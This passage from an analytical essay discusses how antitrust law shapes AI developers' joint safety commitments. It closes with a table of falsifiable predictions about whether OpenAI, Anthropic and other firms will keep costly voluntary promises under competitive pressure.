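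An antitrust exemption would solve this, but it has little support in Washington. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), questioned the companies' sincerity in asking for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at once (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration later called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

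This suspicion has some basis. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) points to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Most of the experts opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance, such as a letter in which the Justice Department reviews a specific plan. Companies currently have little guidance because the Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines on collaboration between competitors at the end of its term, and the Justice Department and the FTC did not ask for views on new guidance until February 2026, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026).

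Developers can still cooperate on measures short of a pause. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal routes give them more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. But Madhavi Singh warns that Project Glasswing, an Anthropic-led consortium that uses AI to find and repair security flaws, could itself violate antitrust law. Legal uncertainty is a real obstacle to joint promises, though a company that didn't want to make one could also use it as an excuse.

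### Four predictions

If the platform record carries over, developers facing more competition or commercial pressure are likely to weaken costly promises that nobody can enforce and keep those that the law requires. The predictions below are conditional, so they remain untested if their conditions never arise.

| Commitment | Condition | Prediction for the following year | What would count against it |
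|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access | A rival's models lead OpenAI's in independent rankings for six months | OpenAI drops the rule or adds an exception | The rule stands with no new exception, and an outside assessor confirms that OpenAI follows it |
| Anthropic gives METR employee-like access and cannot veto its reports | Anthropic's shares are trading publicly, and METR publishes a finding that contradicts its Risk Report | Anthropic reduces METR's access or its freedom to publish | METR confirms that its access and publishing rights are at least as broad as before |
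| Developers mark AI-generated images | A developer that sells in the EU gets a new owner or halves its safety staff, while the EU's marking duty stays in force | It keeps marking them | Most test images from its public tools carry no machine-readable signal |
| Anthropic would expect to pause if its leading rivals verifiably did | US authorities clearly permit a verified joint pause | No two leading developers sign one | At least two sign an agreement with a shared trigger and an outside checker |

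The prediction about OpenAI most directly tests whether a company facing competition will keep a burdensome promise. A new exception should count as weakening the rule even if OpenAI calls it a clarification, because companies have often described narrower rules that way. A serious accident during the year would spoil the test by giving the company a new reason to keep the rule.

If a new owner stopped marking images despite the threat of fines, it would mean that the law protects these promises less than the argument assumes, and that the owner's attitude matters more.

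The prediction about a joint pause would be wrong if rivals signed an agreement soon after the authorities allowed it. That would be encouraging. It would mean antitrust law had been a real obstacle, and Anthropic's argument about collective action would look more like a sincere description of its position than an excuse. If nobody signed despite having permission, developers could no longer blame the law, though they might still disagree about how to verify a pause or what should trigger it.
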